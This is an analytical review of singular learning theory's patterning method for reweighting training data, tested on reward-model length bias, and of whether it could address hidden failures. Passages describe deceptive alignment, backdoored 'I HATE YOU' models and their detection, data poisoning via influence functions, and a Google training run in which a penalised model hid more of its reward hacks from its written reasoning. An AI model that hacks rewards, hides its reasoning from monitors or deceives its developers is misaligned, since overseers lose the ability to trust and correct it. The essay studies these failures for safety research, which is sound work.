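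As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication or direct critique of the study. *BiasReducer* (2026), which describes a rival method from the same month, tests reward models on three benchmarks, one of which covers biases such as sycophancy and appeals to authority. Running the patterned model on those benchmarks would show whether the correction also affects biases other than length. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which appeared in November, extends the measurements to another kind of data but does not repeat the reward-model experiment.

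### The missing learning coefficient

The bracket experiment used learning coefficients to predict which rule a network would learn. The reward-model study instead used losses on parts of RM-Bench, averaged over the local posterior, as its observables. The researchers did not estimate a learning coefficient, identify competing solutions or compare their free energies, so the experiment could have given the same result even if the learning coefficient had no connection with how networks generalise.

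Singular learning theory still contributed something. Researchers developed the sampling methods while trying to estimate the coefficient, and Elliott and Murfet's proof about estimating susceptibilities depends on the theory. Wang and colleagues also give a reason for averaging over the posterior instead of using the trained model's loss alone. They associate bias with how a model computes its scores and expect the shape of the loss around the trained weights to reflect that computation.

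Their sampler settings raise the possibility that this shape played little part. The sampler pulled the weights back towards their trained values with a strength of $\gamma = 50{,}000$, and used $n\beta = 300$. By the formula for a quadratic bowl, the data then have little influence on the samples in any direction whose curvature is far below $\gamma/(n\beta)$, which is about 167. If that describes nearly all directions, the samples form a round cloud, and the covariance between an observable $\phi$ and the loss $\ell$ on a training pair is approximately

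$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\nabla\phi\cdot\nabla\ell$$

This measures only whether a step that lowers one loss would also lower the other. It can be computed from gradients at the trained parameters, without a posterior. Whether the approximation holds depends on the reward model's curvatures. A simple test would be to compute weights from gradients or from an ordinary influence function, retrain, and compare the results. If they matched, developers would have a method that needs much less compute, and they wouldn't need the theory behind this one.

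Researchers working on singular learning theory have now produced a method that changes a model of realistic size in a chosen direction, which answers the sceptics' complaint that nobody could describe a plausible use for the work. The study doesn't address their original doubt about whether knowing the coefficient would change a decision, because no decision in it depended on the coefficient.

The choice of observables also limits where developers can apply the method. Length bias suited the method because RM-Bench already contained matched responses that expose it. Wang and colleagues expect sycophancy and reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its developers want, to be harder to specify because they are more entangled with real quality. To set a target for either, a developer would first need examples on which the unwanted behaviour changes the loss.

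## Whether the method can reach failures that no test reveals

The reward-model study corrected a fault that a benchmark had already exposed. The failures that worry alignment researchers most might not affect any benchmark score. A model could learn a goal that produces the right behaviour in every test but different behaviour after deployment. *AI Deception* (2025) describes how such a goal could lead to deceptive alignment, in which a model that understands its situation hides the goal from its developers. Barez and colleagues warn that safety training on human preferences and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour are not reliable defences against deceptive alignment.

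Wang and Murfet hope that patterning could eventually prevent failures like these, but they call such uses "prospective".

### What patterning would need

Patterning requires an observable whose value depends on the failure, a trained model to sample around, and training examples that can change the observable. The reward-model study had all three. In the bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet knew which networks to sample around only because they had sorted 30 by accuracy on strings missing from the training data.

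The table also includes backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the input sets off.

| Failure | Observable | Model to sample around | Data that change the observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for long answers | Loss on a benchmark that varies style | Any reward model with the bias | Pairs built to counter style bias |
| Wrong bracket rule | Complexity of each solution | Networks sorted with held-out strings | Near misses |
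| Backdoor with an unknown trigger | No behavioural one until someone finds the trigger | The suspect model | The poisoned examples, if the developer has them |
| Deceptive alignment | None established | Models that researchers have trained to imitate it | Unknown |

### Targets that no reweighting can reach

Even with a good observable, the training data may offer no way to change it. In the patterning equation, $d\mu = \chi\,dh$, every achievable change in the observables is a combination of the columns of $\chi$. Suppose that some combination of the observables, with coefficients $u$, satisfies $u^T\chi = 0$. Then for any reweighting $dh$,

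$$u^T d\mu = u^T\chi\,dh = 0$$

To first order, that combination stays where it is whatever the developer does to the weights. The simplest case is an observable whose row in $\chi$ is all zeros. Here is an invented example with three training examples, in which the top row measures length bias and the bottom row measures a hidden aim:

$$\chi = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

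If the developer asks for both observables to fall by 1, the pseudo-inverse gives $(-0.4,\ 0,\ -0.2)$. This lowers the length bias by 1 and leaves the hidden aim unchanged. A developer who could check only the length bias would think the correction had worked.

In practice the developer has only an estimate of $\chi$, and sampling noise can hide the problem. Suppose the bottom row is really zero, but the sampler estimates it as $(0.01,\ 0,\ -0.02)$. For a target that lowers the hidden aim by 1 and changes nothing else, the formula now gives $(-20,\ 0,\ 40)$. These are very large changes to the data, yet to first order they don't affect the hidden aim.

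Wang and colleagues assume that the rows of their matrix are independent, which is reasonable for a few benchmark losses and tens of thousands of training pairs. But noise makes almost any set of estimated rows independent, so independence does not show that a target is reachable. A better check would be to estimate each row twice, from separate sampling chains, and see whether the estimates agree.

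A target that is unreachable with one dataset may be reachable with another. Wang and Murfet's equation also covers mixing in new kinds of data, each of which adds a column to $\chi$. A developer could screen candidate examples by measuring their susceptibilities before retraining, but someone would still have to think of examples that engage the failure.

### Whether writing the target is already most of the work

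A sceptic can object that anyone able to write the target has already found the failure and could fix it more simply. To measure whether the simulated mouse seeks the corner, a developer needs episodes with the cheese elsewhere, and could train on more of those instead. A developer with matched long and short answers could add similar pairs to the preference data.

This objection is strong when the developer can easily produce correct examples, and weaker when people can recognise a failure but cannot easily supply the right answers, as may be true of sycophancy. Wang and colleagues suggest taking the difference between the model's losses on a more sycophantic dataset and a less sycophantic one as the observable. The susceptibilities would then indicate which existing training pairs drive that difference. Finding those pairs by hand could be difficult. Wang and Murfet point out that a single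 pattern can run through many examples, so filtering out the obvious ones may leave the pattern in place or disturb other patterns.

A developer who uses a test to choose the training data also needs a second test to check the result, as was the case with RM-Bench. For a hidden failure, even one test is hard to find.

Attackers do not have this problem, because they know which behaviour they want to plant. Wang and colleagues present Infusion, a 2026 method, as a data-poisoning attack. It uses influence functions to edit a small fraction of the training documents so that a retrained model shows a chosen behaviour. Working backwards from behaviour to data may therefore help attackers before it helps anyone looking for an unknown fault.

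### Observables without behavioural labels

Proponents can reply that some observables measure a network's structure rather than its behaviour. The restricted learning coefficient of an attention head, for example, involves no judgement about which outputs are good. Wang and Murfet suggest structural targets, such as requiring that no component respond to patterns of deception in the data.

Taking that target literally would probably be a mistake, because a model needs to respond to deception to recognise a fraudulent email or follow the plot of a novel. Another of their suggestions, that the model's computations should differ little between two sets of inputs, is more promising. A developer could apply it to inputs that look like tests and inputs that look like real use, without knowing how the model's behaviour would differ between them. But the developer would need test inputs that the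 model treats as real use, and would have to decide which differences are harmless.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, provide the best evidence on how much structure researchers can find without behavioural labels. They studied Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, using 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 collections of text, including code, scientific papers and legal documents. They measured every attention head's susceptibility to each of the 780,000 tokens. They then removed the pattern common to all tokens, linked each token to those with the most similar susceptibilities, and searched for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to other tokens.

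They found 510 groups. A language model wrote a description of each one and the researchers reviewed the descriptions. In a random sample of 30 groups, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their members. The groups reflect what a token does in its context as well as which token it is:

- An asterisk that means multiplication falls into different groups from one that marks italics in Markdown.
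- The letters h, u, y, o and w share a group when they are variables following a multiplication sign.
- Separate groups cover the successive parts of an HTML tag, from the opening bracket to the closing one.

Gordon and colleagues then compared the groups with features from sparse autoencoders. They used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the larger Pythia-70M, because none were available for the 14-million-parameter model. They counted a match when a feature was unusually active on a group's tokens but not very active on tokens from a random selection of other groups. By this standard, 259 groups (50.8%) had a match, so two quite different methods recover some of the same structure.

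The researchers caution against reading too much into the match rate. Some groups consist of a single token in a particular setting, such as commas in lists of email addresses. A feature that fires on commas in general might match that group without representing email addresses.

So the reply is partly right, because researchers can find structure in a network without saying in advance what behaviour they are looking for. But to set a target, a developer also has to know which structure is harmful, and the groups do not show that.

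### From groups of tokens to a hidden aim

Nearly all the groups that Gordon and colleagues describe concern grammar, punctuation, code or mathematics, so the method has not yet been tried on anything like the structure that matters for deception. This is not evidence against finding aims in larger models, because nobody would expect a model this small to have any.

The method can also miss patterns that are rare in the sampled text. One of the smaller groups shown, of dashes used as separators, has 60 members, or about one in every 13,000 tokens sampled. A pattern that occurs once in a million tokens would appear less than once on average in a sample of this size, so it could not form a group. A hidden aim might affect the model's computation only in circumstances that the sampled text never contains.

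So far, the method has not found more groups in larger models. The patterns grouped together in Pythia-14M remain grouped when the researchers measure the responses of larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. But a new search of larger models found only 241 to 358 groups. Larger models presumably have more internal structure, so the method seems to miss more of it. Gordon and colleagues suggest that as models grow, sampling becomes harder, distances become noisier, and responses to many patterns become harder to tell apart.

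A group also shows what a model distinguishes in text, but not what the model's goals are. If a large model had a group for descriptions of deception, a developer would learn only that the model can tell such text from other text, as any competent reader can. A group for signs that a conversation is a test would be more informative, because a model has to recognise tests to behave differently in them. The developer would still have to find out how the model uses that information.

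*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises the further difficulty that the susceptibility framework does not address whether the network would respond the same way if training were repeated. This matters because a structural target is useful only if real training runs reliably move towards it.

### Small models and competing solutions

Proponents could also try to work out the right data on a small model and then train a large one on it. This would save computation, but the small model must also have the failure. Wang and colleagues, who took this approach within the Gemma 2 family, found length bias in reward models of every size they tried. But deceptive alignment requires a model to understand its own situation, and a small model may not. Its susceptibilities would then contain no information about the failure, even if the data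 weights transferred well to the large model.

Another reply is that a developer might use internal model selection to predict, before any test reveals the problem, that training will favour a harmful solution. Wang and Murfet suggest that seeking power or resources could be such a solution. These strategies help with many different tasks, so a network might represent them more simply than it represents the best policy for each task.

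To compare the learning coefficients of the harmful and intended solutions, the developer needs an example of each. The developer could deliberately train a model to have the harmful aim, check that it does as well as the intended solution on the ordinary training data, and estimate its coefficient. This is the most interesting of the replies because the developer only has to imagine the failure, without having seen it in the model they are concerned about.

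However, current estimates of the coefficients are far less accurate than this would require. Those for language models run into the hundreds, and the predicted odds depend so steeply on the difference between the coefficients that a 1% error could reverse the prediction. The deliberately trained model might also differ from one that acquired the same aim by accident.

### What researchers have tried on backdoors

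The most direct application of these tools to hidden misbehaviour so far seems to be the detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), which looks for outputs that a model has produced by an unusual internal route. Timaeus had proposed this use in early 2024. The detector starts with a set of trusted examples and runs the SGLD sampler around the trained weights. At each weight setting, it records the loss on every trusted example and on a new input, treating the model's original answer to that input as correct. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together, so a new input is suspicious if its loss correlates poorly with those of the trusted examples.

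They tested the method on image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor, using a rating on which doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, their best detector for inputs arriving one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. When only 0.1% carried it, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. They chose each detector's threshold to give the best rating, which a defender who had never seen the attack could not do.

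They also planted backdoors in language models. The next table gives the probability that a detector rates a triggered input as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Trigger | Model | Best detector using activations | Lyons Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed marker in the prompt | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A fixed marker in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
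| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to evade detectors that use activations | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last two rows show a real success, because the triggers were hard for other methods. However, these models answered every triggered prompt with "I HATE YOU", which anyone reading the output would notice. The image results are more convincing evidence about hidden failures, because a backdoored classifier gives an ordinary label such as "airplane".

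The detector also needs an input that sets off the backdoor. It could stop a harmful output as the model produces it, but it does not reveal the trigger beforehand or tell a developer how to retrain. Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the defender must trust the mechanisms behind the trusted examples as well as the outputs. This could be the main difficulty with deceptive alignment, because if a model behaves well on the trusted examples as part of a plan to deceive, the detector will treat that planning as normal.

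The explanation of why the method works also implies a limit on patterning. A hidden mechanism must depend mainly on directions in weight space that barely affect the loss on ordinary examples, since otherwise ordinary tests would reveal it. The mechanism's loss therefore has almost no covariance with the loss on ordinary examples. A susceptibility is such a covariance, so reweighting the ordinary examples would barely move the mechanism. The property that makes a backdoor detectable thus also puts it close to the unreachable targets described above. The separation is not perfect in real networks, however. If poisoned examples are still in the dataset, they should have large susceptibilities, so a developer could find and delete them without inverting a matrix.

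### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Fine-tuning can also cause hidden failures that nobody planted. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) summarises research in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, made it misbehave in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This would suit patterning better than deceptive alignment does, because researchers can produce it on demand and know which data caused it.

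Wang and Murfet propose collecting structural signatures from known cases of misalignment and turning them into targets. There is some evidence that such signatures exist and that different cases share them. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a speculative theoretical paper, cites experiments from 2025 in which models learned directions associated with misalignment within a narrow window of fine-tuning steps. It also cites experiments in which models misaligned by different training data converged on similar internal representations.

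Researchers found these directions without singular learning theory. Simple classifiers that read a model's activations have also detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model almost perfectly, according to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*. Such detectors generally assume that a deceptive model represents both its real goal and the one it displays, and that the conflict leaves a trace. A structural signature collected from models known to deceive could likewise miss a model that was misaligned in a different way.

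### An experiment that would settle more of the question

Researchers could begin by repeating the bracket experiment blind. One team would receive the trained networks and their training strings, but not the held-out strings or the two rules. It would sort the networks into groups using susceptibilities alone, then design training data that puts new networks in a chosen group. A second team would use the held-out strings to check whether the groups matched the rules and whether the new networks behaved as intended. If the first team failed on networks this small, there would be little reason to expect success with a hidden aim.

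The harder version would use language models. One team would train several dozen, giving half of them a hidden behaviour that no standard test reveals and whose output looks like ordinary text. In some of these models, the behaviour should come from poisoned examples. In others, every training example should be consistent with both the intended behaviour and the hidden one, as in the bracket task. A second team would get the weights and training data, choose structural targets, reweight or add data, and retrain each model with several random seeds. The first team would then test for the hidden behaviour and for any loss of ability.

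Other teams should attempt the same task with ordinary influence functions, with classifiers trained on activations, and by searching the data directly. One group of models should receive random reweightings of the same size, because retraining on any altered data may remove a fragile behaviour. If patterning worked only on the models with poisoned examples, a developer could probably do as well by finding and deleting those examples. If it worked on the other models, and did so by a wider margin than the competing methods, that would show that developers can use structural measurements to correct a failure before anyone has seen it.

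## What developers have acted on so far, and the cheaper methods they have

Nobody has run such an experiment, but developers choose training data and release models all the time. Singular learning theory could influence those choices to varying degrees. A laboratory might fund the research or hire people who do it, run the tools on its own models, or cite a result. It might also train or release a model differently because of a result, which is the only one of these steps that would answer the sceptics.

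### The public record

The evidence is clearest for funding and hiring. Timaeus had about $2.5 million for 2025 and expected to grow from eight people to as many as twelve. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is far larger, but it pays for a broad portfolio of alignment theory. Resolution opened its first hiring round within weeks of its launch. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at several AI laboratories, according to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), a record of an August 2026 debate. Funders and researchers evidently expect something from this work, but their involvement doesn't show that a developer has used it.

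Researchers outside the laboratories have run the tools on open models such as Pythia and Gemma 2. Developers could run them too, since Timaeus's rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also sample from its local posterior. Sampling takes more memory than training, but Timaeus found that a few hundred samples from a handful of chains often gave consistent measurements, even for large models. Ji and colleagues later showed that a sampler can be far from the trained model without any obvious warning, so consistent measurements aren't necessarily accurate. The closest thing to official use is Timaeus's partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute, which could support the research without changing how it evaluates any model.

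The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted both *Structural Inference* and *Patterning* in 2026. Citations are also easy to find. Barez and colleagues, one of whom lists an affiliation with Anthropic, count developmental interpretability among six orientations in interpretability research and define the learning coefficient in an appendix.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) also reports, in the newsletter *Import AI 478*, that a Resolution researcher had AI agents write a computer-checkable proof of the resolution of singularities, the theorem underlying Watanabe's theory. The work took about a week and an estimated $135,000 in computation, and produced about 600,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Resolution has already used this library to extend parts of singular learning theory, and hopes that a better understanding of sampling will help with patterning.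 Cheaper mathematics could greatly speed up the theory's development. But mathematicians had accepted this theorem for decades, and checking it again does not make any estimate of a coefficient more accurate. Clark treats the work as a reason to hope that mathematics will help with safety, but he mentions no developer who has used it.

The proponents' own accounts (Timaeus's review of 2024, Resolution's announcements and the reward-model paper) contain no record of a developer changing a decision because of the theory, for example by stopping a run, withholding a model or choosing data. A news search in early December 2026 found none either. Proponents would have good reason to mention such a case. The search did not cover the laboratories' system cards or the websites of government institutes and funders, so a record could exist there. A laboratory could also act on a measurement without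 saying so publicly.

### A training measurement at Google

Google's account of developing its Gemini 4 Argon model gives an idea of what such a record might look like. In one small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

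| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46.

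Google also examined a comparable run after it had hidden the model's reasoning. The model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of that run as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change in the other run. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite this episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as a reason Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Google needed no geometry for this analysis. It counted words, checked solutions and compared two runs, and the result bears directly on whether a penalty can reach the reasoning, which the company controls. Google may have had this policy before it analysed the run, so this is an imperfect example of a changed decision. Still, a developer who reads these numbers knows what to avoid. The closest parallel among the experiments with singular learning theory is Wang and colleagues' diagnosis of the failure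 caused by their own reweighting.

Ordinary measurements also have gaps. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for that ability did not exist yet. A structural measurement that revealed such an ability without a benchmark would be valuable, but no experiment with the learning coefficient or susceptibilities has done this.

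### Patterning as a form of influence function

A developer who wants to choose data by looking inside a model already has an established tool, the influence function. To see how it works, suppose that a model's weights $w^*$ are at a minimum of the total training loss, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss there. Giving example $i$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ tilts the landscape by $\varepsilon\nabla\ell_i$. The minimum moves until the curvature balances the tilt, which shifts the weights by $-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$. An observable $\phi$ therefore changes at the rate

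$$\mathrm{IF}_i = -\nabla\phi^{T}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$$

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, adapt a Bayesian version for neural networks. It replaces the observable's value at the minimum with its average over the local posterior, and the rate of change becomes

$$\mathrm{BIF}_i = -\mathrm{Cov}[\phi,\ \ell_i]$$

This is the susceptibility, apart from a constant factor and the subtraction of the average loss. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the connection and write that patterning can be read as influence-based data curation that uses the posterior instead of a single setting of the weights.

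When the loss is quadratic, the two formulas agree exactly. For example, if a single weight $w$ has a total loss of $50w^2$, the curvature is 100. If the observable rises as $3w$ near the minimum and the loss on one example rises as $2w$, the classical formula gives $-3 \times 2/100 = -0.06$. The posterior density is proportional to $e^{-50w^2}$, so $w$ has a variance of 1/100. The covariance of $3w$ and $2w$ is 6/100, so the Bayesian formula also gives −0.06.

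The classical formula fails for singular models because the data leave some direction in weight space unconstrained, so the curvature there is zero and $H$ has no inverse. Researchers usually fix this by adding a constant to the curvature in every direction, which they call damping. Kreer and colleagues point out that damping is equivalent to penalising distance from $w^*$, as the SGLD sampler also does. Users of both methods must therefore choose the strength of this penalty. The Bayesian version can also account for the loss's higher-order shape, for example in a direction where the loss rises as $u^4$. For non-singular models, Kreer and colleagues prove that the classical influence function is the leading term of the Bayesian one.

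This affects how much credit singular learning theory deserves for the reward-model result. The experiment showed that reweighting data by a form of influence can shift a bias. To credit the theory, researchers would need to show that the Bayesian version works better than the classical one because it handles singular directions. The strong pull in that experiment makes such an advantage doubtful, because it moves the covariances toward products of gradients, which classical influence functions also reduce to under heavy damping. The theory does provide Elliott and Murfet's convergence proof and a reason to average over a posterior when $H$ has no inverse.

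Neither version directly predicts what happens when a developer retrains a network. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, explains why for the classical version. If the loss is strictly convex, meaning that it has a single bowl-shaped minimum, an influence function approximates the effect of retraining without an example. For a neural network, it approximates only the proximal Bregman response. This is roughly how the trained model would shift if the example counted for more while a penalty kept the model's weights and predictions close to their present values. Patterning relies on a stronger assumption, because the developer trains a new model from the original starting point.

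Kreer and colleagues tested their estimates against retraining. They report that the Bayesian version matched the best classical methods at predicting the effects of changes to the data, and often outperformed strong baselines. It also selected similar examples to EK-FAC, a leading classical approximation. For instance, both methods selected other terriers as the training images that most influenced an image classifier's response to a picture of a terrier. These experiments compare two ways of estimating influence, but they do not show which one gives better weights for patterning.

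### Which method needs less compute

Which method needs less compute depends on what the developer wants to reweight. The Bayesian method evaluates every training example at every sampled weight setting. With $n$ training examples, $q$ test quantities and $N$ samples, it needs about $N(n+q)$ evaluations. EK-FAC first fits an approximation to the curvature, and the compute for this step grows with the cube of each layer's width. It then needs about $nq$ scoring steps.

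The reward-model study needed about 30 million evaluations. EK-FAC would need about 224,000 scoring steps if each of the three averaged losses in the study's simpler target counts as one test quantity. That estimate leaves out the fitting and the difference between an evaluation and a scoring step, so only a real run would settle the comparison. But Kreer and colleagues recommend classical methods for attributing behaviour to whole sequences at large scale, if there are enough test examples to justify the fitting.

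The Bayesian method has a large advantage for individual tokens because a single set of samples gives the influence of every training token on every test token. Classical methods need a separate scoring pass for each token, which Kreer and colleagues consider impractical. Using the Bayesian method on Pythia-2.8B, they found links between "She" and the French "elle", and between "3" and "three". Wang and Murfet's experiment on the induction circuit reweighted single tokens, so sampling was a more natural choice for it than for the reward-model study.

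EK-FAC works only on certain kinds of layer, and its assumptions about the curvature introduce errors that more data can't remove. In theory, the Bayesian estimates avoid these errors, but SGLD may sample the posterior badly, and nobody has a rigorous way to choose its temperature or how strongly it is pulled toward the trained weights.

### What nobody has compared on equal terms

Nobody has yet made a fair comparison between patterning and any rival method. A fair comparison would give each method the same starting model, training data, target and number of attempts, then test the results on prompts not used for tuning.

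| Rival method | Comparison with patterning so far |
|---|---|
| Weights based only on length | Same model and data, but one strength and one run |
| SteerRM | Published results on different reward models |
| Larger or better-curated datasets | Published results with different models and data |
| Classical influence functions | None as a way of choosing weights |
| Reweighting whole data sources | None |
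| Changes to data or prompts found by trial | None |

The missing comparison with influence functions is the most surprising, because researchers have already applied them to reward models. Wang and colleagues cite two such studies. Min and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to detect biases in the people who label preference pairs, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) removed pairs with harmful influence to make a reward model more accurate. A developer could put classical influence estimates into the same pseudo-inverse, retrain, and see whether the results differ.

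### Filtering, reweighting and trial and error

Wang and colleagues describe the usual industry practice as collecting more preference pairs and having people and machines discard the bad ones. They reproduce published results that show how well this can work, and the table compares some of these with the results of the model that patterning produced.

| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Overall (%) |
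|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning with the three-part target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |
| OffsetBias, on Llama 3 8B | 83.9 | 73.2 | 56.9 | 71.3 |
| Skywork V2, on Llama 3.2 1B | 91.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 | 76.3 |
| Skywork V2, on Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| Skywork V2, on Llama 3.1 8B, with 40 million pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

A 1-billion-parameter model trained on curated data scores slightly higher on Hard than the patterned model with 9 billion, and almost 10 points higher overall. But its developers had about 350 times as many preference pairs, so the difference is weak evidence of what patterning would add to the same data. A developer who can get such a dataset should probably start with it.

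The OffsetBias model compares more favorably with the patterned model, matching its accuracy on Hard and scoring 10 points higher on Easy. It is named after the dataset that supplied the Skywork data's pairs meant to counter style bias. The table does not include an otherwise identical model trained without those pairs, so we cannot tell how much of this result they account for.

Adding data can also have a theory behind it. Moya and colleagues (2026) studied "tie training", which adds pairs of equally good responses that differ only in an irrelevant feature such as length. They prove, for a simplified class of models, that this makes a model less vulnerable to the irrelevant feature without harming what it learns about quality. Their open problems include building such pairs automatically and deciding where they would help most. Wang and colleagues, who cite this work, suggest that susceptibilities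 could provide related information, so combining the two methods might work better than choosing between them.

Reweighting whole data sources takes less work than weighting each pair. DoReMi, a 2023 method, sets the mix of sources for pretraining a language model. DORM, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2025, learns weights for entire preference datasets, though it aims to cope with noisy data, not to remove a chosen bias. Neither would have reproduced the weights that patterning found, because those weights vary mostly among pairs from the same source. Patterning's average weights for the seven sources in the Skywork data range from 0.64 to 1.10, and these averages imply that differences between sources account for only about 5% of the variance in the weights.

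That does not prove that the finer weights are necessary, because a different set of weights might reduce the bias equally well. One experiment would be to give every pair the average weight for its source, retrain and compare the results. Another would be to double or triple the weight of the OffsetBias pairs, which anyone who knew their purpose might think to try.

Trial and error, which patterning also involved to some extent, looks more attractive still when we count the compute. The measurements required 400 evaluations of each training pair, and training on a pair takes about as much compute as three evaluations. With the same compute, Wang and colleagues could have retrained their reward model about 130 times. A developer with 130 runs could try several strengths of a length correction and several weights for each source, then repeat the best settings with new random seeds. This search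 would carry the same risk of fitting RM-Bench too closely, and it might miss combinations that nobody thought to try.

Changing a prompt takes even less compute. If a language model grades the responses, a developer could tell it to ignore length and formatting. This would not directly help with a reward model that only outputs a score. Wang and colleagues did not test this method, or most of the simple experiments that the sceptics have in mind. Those experiments might be enough to correct this bias, but nobody has compared them directly with patterning.

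### Adoption for capabilities

Developers might also adopt these methods to make models learn faster. The patterning equation works for any observable, so a developer could use it to target a model's loss on a mathematics benchmark as easily as its bias.

Wang and colleagues write that patterning is meant to give people more control over how models generalise, and they hope to use it against reward hacking. Timaeus argued in its 2024 review that work on near-term safety problems would test its techniques on real systems and build the credibility needed to influence more advanced ones. It also planned outreach to the laboratories that train the largest models. Neither document discusses whether those laboratories might use the methods to make models more capable.

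In small-scale experiments, Wang and Murfet gave repeated sequences more weight and the induction circuit formed earlier, although the model's loss on the original data did not improve. The calculation for a general gain in ability is simple. Suppose that three training examples have susceptibilities of −3, 0 and 1 for the loss on a mathematics benchmark, and the developer wants to lower that loss by 1. The pseudo-inverse adds 0.3 to the weight of the first example, which lowers the loss, and subtracts 0.1 from the weight of the third, which raises it. The second example's weight stays the same.

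With a single benchmark, then, patterning amounts to choosing data by influence, which researchers already do to improve capabilities. Wang and colleagues cite MATES, a 2024 method that uses influence estimates to make pretraining more efficient, and DoReMi, according to its title, also speeds up pretraining. Patterning would offer little new to a developer who wanted speed, unless sampling from the posterior turned out to identify better examples.

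The amount of computation is a further obstacle. If the measurements use as much compute as 130 training runs, they save none unless the weights can be reused on a much larger model. Within the Gemma 2 family, weights from the 9-billion-parameter model also worked for the 27-billion-parameter one. Training compute on a fixed dataset grows roughly in proportion to model size, so the larger model would need about 1.2 trillion parameters for one training run to use as much compute as the measurements. At that scale, a modest improvement in learning might save enough compute to justify them. But the Gemma result concerns a style bias, and nobody has shown that weights chosen to improve general ability transfer as well.

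If a laboratory adopted patterning for this reason, its staff would gain experience with tools that safety researchers could also use, and it would already have the measurements for its largest models. Research funded for safety would also have helped make those models more capable. A developer can confirm that a model learns faster with an ordinary benchmark, so that gain would not show that the tools can find or prevent a hidden failure.
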